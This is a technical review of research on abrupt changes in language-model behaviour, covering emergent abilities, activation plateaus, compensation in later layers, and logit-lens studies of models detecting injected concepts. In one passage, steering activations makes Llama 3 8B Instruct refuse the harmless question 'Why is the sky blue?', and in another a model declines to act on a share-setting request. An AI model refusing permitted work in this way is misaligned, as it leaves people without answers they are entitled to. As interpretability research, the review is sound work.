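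Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps came mainly from the choice of score and, to a lesser extent, from tests with too few questions. In their mathematical model, the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size. The exact-match score on L tokens is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p.

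Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

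Schaeffer and colleagues then went through BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Exact match and multiple-choice grading, which both have thresholds, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent there. In the LaMDA family, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They also created a jump deliberately by training small networks to reconstruct images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a cutoff jumped. They say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to come from the analysis.

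*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) measures how strongly scores correlate with training compute at each step of multiple-choice scoring. The first step computes the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions in one science test. Converting the likelihood into a probability among the offered options weakened the correlations, and converting that probability into accuracy weakened them much more.

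Log-likelihood can also mislead. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model can assign the correct option a higher probability without getting any better at choosing it, because the wrong options may become more likely too. If the right answer rises from 1% to 10% and its only rival from 2% to 20%, the log-likelihood rises a lot, but the right answer still has a third of their combined probability, and the logit difference between them stays at −0.69. This is a good reason to prefer a logit difference over the likelihood of a single answer.

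Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets, plotting performance against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths problems. The threshold remained when they scored the exam questions by the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

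The tipping point also remained under the Brier score, although this depends on what counts as improvement. The score had been improving before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues point out that a model can improve on it without learning anything about the questions. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each gets 0.75 (lower is better). Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as real improvement, and the models reached those only after the tipping point.

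So a threshold in the scoring cannot explain this bend. The softmax is also an unlikely explanation, at least for questions on which a model gives each option about 25%, because that probability is far from the flat ends of the softmax and would respond to a change in the logits. But Du and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb, which is a much weaker finding than a sudden jump. They report averages over many questions, so results on individual questions could have changed more abruptly than the curves do.

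Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied variation between training runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. The seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the mean over all runs and the share of successful runs grew more gradually. The averaging effect seen across prompts also occurs here across training runs.

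To rule out the exact-match score as the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which has no threshold but still reflects the worst error. The runs still fell into two clusters. They ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, resetting its last attention layer and output matrix 80 times with different random values and training each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One cluster of copies scored near 0% because they failed to give answers in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of negative log-likelihood also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). In some other settings, clusters appeared in the log-likelihood but not in the accuracy.

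These results are strong evidence that continuous scores don't always remove jumps. However, the MMLU result is mostly about learning a format, and clusters among separately trained networks don't show that any one of them changes abruptly when perturbed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but that others appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during a single training run. It leaves open which behavioural transitions reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

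### Ten intensity words and five numbers

The scoring explanation is plausible but unproven for Tabach's (2026) experiment in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to give architects more time for innovation and to set the new share of time as a number. Each request described the increase with one of ten words, such as "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically". The word is the dose, in an order that Tabach assumed. Tabach ran each word 30 times at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding.

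The ten words gave only five distinct median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 0.50 in all 30 runs. "Moderately" gave 0.45, and the stronger words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70. Plotted in Tabach's order, the medians stay flat, dip, and then climb in steps.

Greedy decoding could produce the flat stretch, because the model's preference for a higher number might grow with each word without ever overtaking its preference for 0.50. The model may also favour round numbers. When Tabach stated the current share in the prompt, round shares tended to get round answers and shares like 18% or 53% did not, though Tabach calls this observation preliminary. When Tabach asked for exact values, the program recorded exactly those values, so the collapse must have happened before the number left the model.

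Tabach repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7, which allows less probable tokens, and found six distinct medians instead of five. This is only weak evidence against greedy decoding as the cause, because the test is not very sensitive. Dividing the logits by 0.7 favours the leading token more than sampling at a temperature of 1 does. If the probability of answering 0.50 were 97% for "slightly" and 90% for "mildly" at a temperature of 1, it would rise to 99.3% and 95.8% at 0.7. The expected number of other answers in 30 runs would then be 0.2 for "slightly" and 1.3 for "mildly", and both medians would still be 0.50.

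An internal measurement could settle the matter, but it would need an open model that shows the same collapse, since Tabach had only API access to Claude. For each word, the experimenter would let the model write the answer up to "0." and record the logit difference between "6" and "5" as the next digit. If that difference rises from "slightly" to "mildly" while "5" remains the top choice, the words still have graded effects and the collapse happens when the token is chosen. If the difference varies no more across the four words than across several paraphrases of one instruction, the collapse happens earlier. The paraphrases are needed as a baseline because two different prompts practically never give identical logits. To capture differences in the second digit, the experimenter could also average all possible shares, weighted by their probabilities.

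If the collapse does occur earlier, the next step is to compare the activations for the four words layer by layer, at the last position before the digit. A probe would have to detect intensity, because the words are different tokens and a probe could tell them apart by that alone. The experimenter should train it on sentences about other subjects.

The same measurement would help explain two more features of the results. Tabach suggests that the model may take "moderately" to mean restraint. If so, the dip comes from the assumed order of the words and would already appear in the logits. Tabach also didn't test an instruction without an intensity word. If that also gives 0.50 with the same logit difference, the weak words have no effect on this answer, and greedy decoding isn't masking a graded signal.

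### A smooth logit difference under a sharp score

An experimenter can record the logit difference for each prompt at closely spaced doses. If it changes steadily where the score jumps, and the answer is a single token with only one rival, the jump must arise in the softmax or the scoring, because those steps receive only the logit difference from the model. The experimenter can confirm this by calculating the score from the recorded logit differences and checking that it matches the observed curve.

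The jump may still matter to the model's users. In Tabach's tests with a current share of 89%, the model declined to act in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically" and in 2 of 30 with "drastically". Even if the logits behind these decisions were close, the user would get an action in one case and none in the other.

A smooth logit difference also doesn't rule out an abrupt change in earlier layers. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of contributions from two parts of the network. If one contribution jumps from 0 to 4 at some dose and the other drops by 4 at the same dose, the two changes cancel. A model could switch from one way of reaching its answer to another like this, and only measurements inside the network would reveal the switch.

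With longer answers, greedy decoding can also create abrupt changes inside the model, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If the first word flips from "Yes" to "No" at dose 4, the explanation that follows will usually flip too. Activations at the tenth word may then jump even though the logit difference at the first word changed smoothly. An experimenter who measured only at the tenth word would wrongly conclude that the bend began in the representation. The experimenter can check for this by forcing the model to begin with the same words at every dose and measuring again at the same position. If the jump disappears, it came from the choice of the first word.

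## Bends that arise between the model's layers

If a bend already appears in the activations before the final normalisation, the readout and scoring cannot have caused it, because both come later. The best-studied bend of this kind is the activation plateau, a range of doses over which changes to an early activation hardly affect later layers. Past the edge of the plateau, a small further change affects them a great deal.

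### Measuring a plateau

The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and stores the residual stream at a late layer. In further runs on the same prompt, the experimenter alters an early activation in small steps, usually at the last token only, and lets the remaining layers compute as normal. The curve to plot is the distance between the altered run and the original run at the late layer,

D(d) = ‖h_d(late) − h_0(late)‖

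where d is the dose and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

Measuring after the softmax can produce a plateau even when the model's state changes at a constant rate. Many experiments use the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the logit difference between two answers falls steadily from 2 to −2. The first unit of the fall adds 0.07 to the KL divergence, the second 0.26, the third 0.50 and the fourth 0.69, so the curve starts out almost flat. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When they perturbed the model in a straight line just before the output matrix, the KL divergence still produced a step-like curve. They therefore used the distance between activations for their main results.

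The unit of dose needs some care as well. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so what matters to the next layer is mostly the direction of the activation. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation a, and just as long as a, turns it by 45°. Doubling the push brings the angle only to 63°, and tripling it to 72°. Equal steps in steering strength thus become smaller and smaller turns, and the curve may flatten at high doses for that reason alone. A norm-matched perturbation avoids this by rotating the activation at constant length:

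a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and the dose is the angle θ. If the later layers passed the change along unaltered, the distance would be 2‖a‖ sin(θ/2), which is nearly linear in θ up to 90°, so a plateau is a clear departure from it.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim Research Report: Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. For activations from real text, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution showed no such delay. The KL divergence tends to flatten the start of any curve, but this flattening can't explain why the two kinds of activation differ, and the difference also appeared in the distance at a late layer.

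### Stable regions and artificial activations

Perturbing in random directions can show how wide a plateau is, but not what lies beyond it. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead interpolated between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last word. They recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, then ran the model with A + t(B − A) in place of A for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. For each run, they measured the distance between the activation after the last layer, before the output matrix, and the same activation in the original run.

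When the two prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the curve for the small model Qwen2-0.5B stayed flat, jumped and went flat again. When the prompts described a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream is divided into stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less.

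Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave nearly straight curves. The curves became steeper with more training and, among trained models, with size. They measured steepness as the median, across pairs, of each pair's steepest slope, so the steepening isn't an effect of averaging over pairs.

A region boundary is also not simply the point where one gate in the network switches on. A layer contains thousands of gates, each of which lets a signal through or largely blocks it depending on the sign of its input. Between two dissimilar prompts, the inputs to hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, while the output crossed only one boundary. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

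To find out what distinguishes real activations, Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial ones with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One version copied only how often the chosen directions occur and how strongly they are active. A second version also copied the angles between them. They pushed each activation towards a random target in steps of 0.5 and recorded when the distance at the end of the network passed 20. Real activations needed the most steps. The second version needed more than the first, but no more than random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

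Even around real activations, the plateaus in this experiment weren't truly flat. The distance rose linearly from the start, with a slope that varied from case to case, and then much faster. By the stricter standard set out earlier, such a curve has a change of slope but no flat stretch. Any threshold dose below which "nothing happens" therefore depends on the cutoff the experimenter chooses.

### Single features and mixtures of features

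One explanation for plateaus is that later layers remove noise. Researchers commonly assume that a language model represents more features (such as "this text is French") than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature slightly disturbs the measurement of others. Theoretical work predicts that a network computing with such features must suppress these disturbances while letting real features through. Such a network should therefore respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

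In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, whose model family was the exception in 2024. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured the distance at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is where this distance first passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response to the less effective one.

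They compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture, their model predicts a plateau-breaking angle θ that satisfies

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

The exponent p describes how much more easily the pure directions break the plateau than mixtures of them do. If either direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, then with p = 2 an even mixture also breaks it at 30°, so only the size of the perturbation matters. As p grows without limit, the mixture's angle approaches 45°, because the plateau then breaks only when the perturbation's component along one of the two directions is large enough by itself.

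Some of the candidate features were contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from MELBO, an automatic search for the directions with the largest effect on later layers, and from a sparse autoencoder. The controls were random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and averaged differences between randomly paired activations.

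| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The random differences are the most important control because they are constructed in the same way as the contrastive directions but have no shared concept. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions, but Heimersheim lost confidence in that result after working on *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), which proposed a better baseline.

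The effect is consistent but small. The median p for contrastive directions was 2.30, which in the example above moves the mixture's angle from 30° to 31.5°. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, p stayed above 2 in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of distance. It also stayed above 2 when they added the perturbation to the activation instead of rotating it.

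In a small artificial network built to remove noise, whose features were known exactly, the exponent p was between 3 and 3.4. It dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. The low values in language models could therefore come from imperfect candidate directions. The artificial network shows that error correction can produce an exponent above 2, but something else might produce one too.

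In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent p and found some that didn't behave like features. This counts against feature-specific error correction, or at least against p as a sign of it. It would also have counted against feature-specific error correction if contrastive directions had given the same exponent as random differences, but they gave a different one.

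They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness learned in training. A model that answers correctly has to treat many slightly different prompts alike, and this alone would make it insensitive to small changes around real activations. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface, and later layers may bring nearby points back to it.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this second alternative in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They inserted artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B and tracked how each layer changed their length. Real activations usually get longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often got shorter at first, then approached the normal rate of growth over later layers. This suggests the network moves artificial activations towards regions where real ones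 lie, although growth rate is only an indirect sign of location.

Finlayson and colleagues also measured how fast the output of several layers moves as the input turns. On a circle through two real activations, they found a slow stretch around each and a fast one between them. Two artificial activations usually lay in the same slow stretch. The peak speed distinguished real from artificial pairs almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 to 1.00 for the models they tested, where 0.5 is chance, but the speed at a single activation did not distinguish them. That fits poorly with the flatter plateaus Giglemiani and colleagues found around real activations, though the two groups used different models and measured across different numbers of layers.

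### Normalisation, attention or compensation

Some operation in the layers has to produce the plateaus, and normalisation is an obvious candidate. Besides flattening the curve at high doses, as described above, it bends the curve when an experimenter moves in a straight line between two activations, A and B. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, the point halfway between them has only 71% of their length. The direction therefore turns twice as fast there as at either end, which gives a mild S-shape. But this effect can't be the whole explanation. Plateaus also appear when the experimenter rotates at constant length, which should remove the bend, and untrained networks with the same normalisation, which should show the bend too, had curves close to straight.

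Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tested normalisation more directly by comparing standard GPT-2 Large with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it. The two versions' curves were almost identical. Normalisation may still contribute to the curve's shape in ordinary models, because the standard version's residual stream gets shorter near the boundary, so the same change rotates it through a larger angle there. The altered model was also first trained with normalisation, and fine-tuning may have shifted normalisation's role to other parts of the model.

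Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, could also create a plateau. It weights the tokens with a softmax over scores. Suppose one of two tokens scores 6 higher than the other, and each unit of dose reduces that difference by 2. As the dose rises from 0 to 4, that token's weight goes from 99.8% to 98%, 88%, 50% and 12%. If this caused the plateau, the recorded attention weights would switch near the boundary, and holding attention's output constant would remove the plateau.

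Shinkle and Heimersheim held attention constant by replacing each attention block's output at every step with its average over all steps. The plateau remained almost unchanged. When they did the same to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, the plateau disappeared. This is good evidence against saturated attention as the cause of the plateau, at least in the one model they tested.

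The plateau also grew flatter, and its boundary sharper, with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement, rather than beginning at a particular layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLPs were most sensitive to their input near the boundary, and that these sensitivities roughly multiplied from layer to layer. If each layer shrank small differences by 5% inside the plateau and enlarged them by 5% at the boundary, then after 30 layers the differences would be 0.21 and 4.3 times their original size, a ratio of 20, although no single layer did anything abrupt. Because a bend can build up gradually like this, the experimenter should plot D at every layer rather than search for the one where the bend starts.

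The remaining candidate is compensation, in which later parts of the network offset a change made earlier. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they disabled one attention layer, another partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this effect to normalisation in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Removing a component's output can shorten the residual stream, and normalisation then divides by a smaller length, which enlarges everything that is left.

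Compensation that grows in proportion to the dose makes the behavioural curve less steep but doesn't bend it. Suppose a perturbation of dose d would lower the logit difference by d, and later parts of the network restore 0.9d. The result is a straight line with a tenth of the slope. A plateau with an edge requires compensation that has a limit. If the later parts can restore at most 1.8, they reach their limit at d = 2, and from there the logit difference falls ten times as fast. Compensation that starts only above some dose would produce the opposite shape, a steep start followed by a flatter stretch.

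Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, directly measured how compensation changes with dose. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps, or doses, from their normal value to the value they had for the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, approximately in a straight line. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the original signal, but less as it weakened. Depending on the model, a line fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two held-out doses. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

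These units are therefore active even within the normal range, where they would only make the behavioural curve less steep. Beyond that range the response levelled off, which could produce the edge of a plateau, but Ahmad and colleagues fitted their line only inside the normal range and studied only one kind of question.

Compensation and the MLP explanation also overlap. A perturbation stays in the residual stream unless later layers add something that cancels it, so if the MLPs only failed to respond, D would still grow with the dose. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports such cancellation after a steering vector is injected. The part of the change along the vector shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. The growing length of the residual stream can't explain this, because the measurement is of absolute size, not share of the total. But an experiment at one strength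 can't show that cancellation produces a plateau, because a linear response stays linear if the same fraction is lost at every dose. Testing this would require repeating the experiment at every dose and checking whether the surviving fraction rises at the boundary.

Knowing which signals the later layers cancel would help distinguish compensation from error correction. Error correction should remove mixtures and leave real features mostly alone, whereas the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found oppose the signal that carries the answer.

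### From distance to behaviour

The distance between two activations does not determine whether the model's answers differ. Ignoring normalisation, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" depends only on the final activation's component along one vector, the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix. If that vector has length one, moving the activation 1 unit along it changes the logit difference by 1, while moving it 10 units at right angles has no effect. A large jump in D may therefore leave the answer unchanged, and a model close to a tie may change its answer in the middle of a plateau.

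To connect the distance to the model's prediction, the experimenter has to record the logit difference on the same prompts and at the same doses. D. Janiak and colleagues did this for three dissimilar pairs of prompts. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed much the same curve as the distance, so in those cases the boundary did matter for the prediction.

Finlayson and colleagues used the slow stretches, which they call basins, to predict behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese at layer 16 and recorded the script of the most probable next token. Activations in one basin led to English tokens, and activations in the neighbouring basin led to Chinese ones. They then chose a separate steering strength for each token so that the activation landed at the point in the Chinese basin where layers 16 to 19 responded most slowly.

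On text from a source not used for tuning, the method left 6.6% of the most probable tokens non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 3.9% when the ideal strength was picked for each token by looking at the output. (Tokens that belong to no one language, such as punctuation, counted as neither Chinese nor non-Chinese.) The improvement is modest, but the method chose the strength from the behaviour of four middle layers without checking the output, so those layers contain some information about the strength at which the output will change.

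In another test, moving only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals was enough to make the model refuse to answer. To find out whether a plateau causes the flat part of a behavioural curve, an experimenter would have to remove the plateau, for instance by holding the MLPs' outputs constant, and check whether the behaviour then changes from the first dose.

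## Following a yes-or-no answer through the layers with the logit lens

For a yes-or-no question, the logit lens can show which answer a perturbation favours, whereas the distance between two activations shows only how much the perturbation has changed a layer. The experimenter applies the lens after every layer and records the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Researchers have come closest to combining this measurement with a graded perturbation in a task where they add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices.

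### The injected-concept task

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced the task with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make the injected vectors, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. An answer counted as a success if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

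Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, and the answers became incoherent at high strengths, so the success rate rises and then falls as strength increases. The answers alone can't explain why it rises. A weak injection might leave the later layers unchanged, or it might change them too little to alter the word the model writes.

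### "Yes" in the middle layers and "no" at the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the task on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. They added the vector in layers 21 to 42 at strength 20, but only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. They removed it before asking the question, so the injection could affect the answer only through the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. They began the model's answer for it with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next token was "yes".

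On average over nine concepts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how a model could access its earlier activations, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The softmax explains very little of this difference. In log-odds, the injection added about 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it. If it had added 0.4 in both cases, the probability with the document would have reached only 1.2%. These log-odds estimates and the 1.2% are rough, because the published probabilities are rounded averages.

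With the logit lens, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no sign of the injection until about layer 48, several layers after the last one they had altered. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in the injected runs. That probability fell sharply over the last two or three layers. The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, and the information about the right number rose and fell in a similar way. With the explanatory document, this information reached 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17 at layer 62, then dropped.

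This late-layer attenuation is a change in the representation, although it happens just before the output. The lens applies the same normalisation and output matrix at every layer, so its result can fall between layers 60 and 64 only if the activations change.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but tested none of them. Training on human feedback may have discouraged the model from making unusual claims about itself, such claims may be rare in the original training text, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, favour the human-feedback explanation for a different model, in which they also found "gate" features that produce a default "no".

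Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also showed late-layer attenuation. The document's effect was less consistent. In the Llama model, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then reported an injection in 97% of the runs that had none.

Each model received injections at only one strength, so these results describe a trajectory over layers. The climb after layer 48 is plotted against depth, although it resembles the steep part of a behavioural curve, and it doesn't show whether half the strength would have produced half the effect or none. The runs without an injection add a second strength, zero, but two points are too few to show the shape of the curve between them.

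### Many strengths and many layers

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) varied the injection strength in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B, at one layer per trial. The main analysis covers 61,575 trials on Qwen (15 layers and five strengths) and 26,272 on Llama (eight layers and four strengths). Averaged over strengths, Qwen's rate of claimed detections ranged from 3.6% for injections at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. Llama's ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. There were no claimed detections in the trials without an injection (30 on Qwen and 50 on Llama).

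Two scoring choices make it hard to read a dose curve from these rates. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of the denominator, which can by itself change the shape of the curve. They also tried nine strengths on Llama, from 3 to 11, but kept only 7 to 10. They kept a strength only if at least 5% of answers (41 of 821 concepts) were coherent at every layer and the detection rate was at least 25% at the best layer. The detection requirement removes the low end of the dose range, where a flat stretch would be.

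The sampling settings could also add a flat stretch to the behavioural curve. Lederman and Mahowald used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 80% of the probability. If the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and the program applies the temperature first, this rule excludes "yes" whenever its original probability is below about 27%. The probability of "yes" could therefore rise from 1% to 25% without the model ever answering "yes".

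The logit lens avoids this problem. For 50 of the concepts, Lederman and Mahowald took the trials in which the model coherently answered "no" and followed the ratio of the two probabilities through the layers. In the middle layers it was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. The comparison has a simple meaning in logits, because the softmax's denominator cancels:

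ratio with injection / ratio without = exp(Δ with − Δ without)

A factor of 10 corresponds to a shift of 2.3 in the logit difference Δ, and a factor of 1,000 corresponds to a shift of 6.9. An appendix to the same paper gives factors of 10⁶ to 10¹², which correspond to shifts of 14 to 28, for what appear to be the same trials. Because of this discrepancy, the size of the effect is unclear, although its direction is clear.

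Even when the factor is large, "yes" can still be less likely than "no". If Δ is −10 without an injection, a thousandfold rise in the odds of "yes" brings it to about −3.1, and "yes" still has only 4% of the two answers' combined probability. It would help to show Δ next to the ratio.

The late fall in these trials is also partly due to how Lederman and Mahowald chose them. All of them ended in "no", so any lead for "yes" in the middle layers almost had to disappear by the end. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged over all their trials, so the late fall they found is better evidence of attenuation.

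### Layers and strengths in one table

To find a threshold, the experimenter needs to use the lens to measure Δ at every strength and at several layers after the injection layer. The injection layer, the prompt and the token position (just before the first word of the answer) stay fixed. The numbers below are an invented example for a model with 64 layers.

| Strength | Δ after layer 40 | Layer 50 | Layer 60 | Layer 64 (output) | Probability of "yes" | Greedy answer |
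|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −6 | −6 | 0.2% | no |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −6 | 0.2% | no |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | no |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −4 | 1.8% | no |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 27% | no |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 88% | yes |

Each row shows how the value changes across layers at one strength, and each column shows how it changes with strength at one layer. At layers 50 and 60, the value changes linearly with strength. At the output, it stays at −6 up to strength 2 and then climbs, so the threshold arises between layers 60 and 64, where the last layers cancel only the first 7 units of the rise. Greedy decoding delays the visible change further. The model first answers "yes" at strength 5, although "yes" is already ahead at layer 60 at strength 3.

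The row for strength 3 resembles the trajectory that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found, with "yes" ahead in the later middle layers and "no" ahead at the output. But a model without a threshold could produce the same row. Suppose the last layers subtracted 7 at every strength, including zero. The output column would be −13, −10, −7, −4, −1 and 2. These values form a straight line and match the original column from strength 3 upwards.

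With other patterns, the bend would originate elsewhere. If the column for layer 50 were already flat up to strength 2 and steep after that, the threshold would lie at or before layer 50, possibly in an activation plateau close to the injection. If every column were straight, including the output, the bend in the answers would come from the softmax or the scoring. If the output column rose and then fell while the column for layer 60 kept rising, the last layers would be removing more than each further unit of strength adds.

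The layer at which "yes" overtakes "no" may also change with the injection strength. If "yes" builds up gradually, a stronger injection will push it past "no" at an earlier layer. The onset near layer 48 may therefore be specific to strength 20, so it would be a mistake to call it the layer where detection happens.

Neither group has published such a table. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could produce one with a modest amount of compute. Their main experiment took about 75 GPU-hours for 24 versions of the prompt at one strength, so two versions at ten strengths should take about as many. The obvious two to compare would be the versions with and without the explanatory document. If the document changes only the last layers, the columns for layer 60 should look the same in both.

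### A shift towards "yes" on any question

An injection might simply make "yes" more likely whatever the question. The rising "yes" in the lens would then have nothing to do with detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* gives the best evidence for this objection. The researchers injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at eight layers and five strengths and recorded the logit difference between "YES" and "NO". They did the same with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For each combination of layer and strength, they calculated

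net shift = (Δ with injection − Δ without), for the detection question, minus the same difference for the factual questions

At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection raised Δ by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Over all 40 combinations, the two shifts were almost identical (r = 0.999), and the net shift averaged −0.01. The usual measure gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5, but this was relative to the model's initial preference for "NO" (Δ = −3.96). After the injection, Δ still averaged about −0.8, so the model still preferred "NO".

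Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But counting answers is a weak test, because a question with an obvious answer starts far from the point where the answer would change. One of the controls in *Latent Introspection* has the same problem. On questions with a clear "yes" or "no" answer, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. If such a question starts at a log-odds of −12, adding the full 4.4 from the detection question would bring it to −7.6, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.0006% to 0.05%. The control would have missed a general shift of that size.

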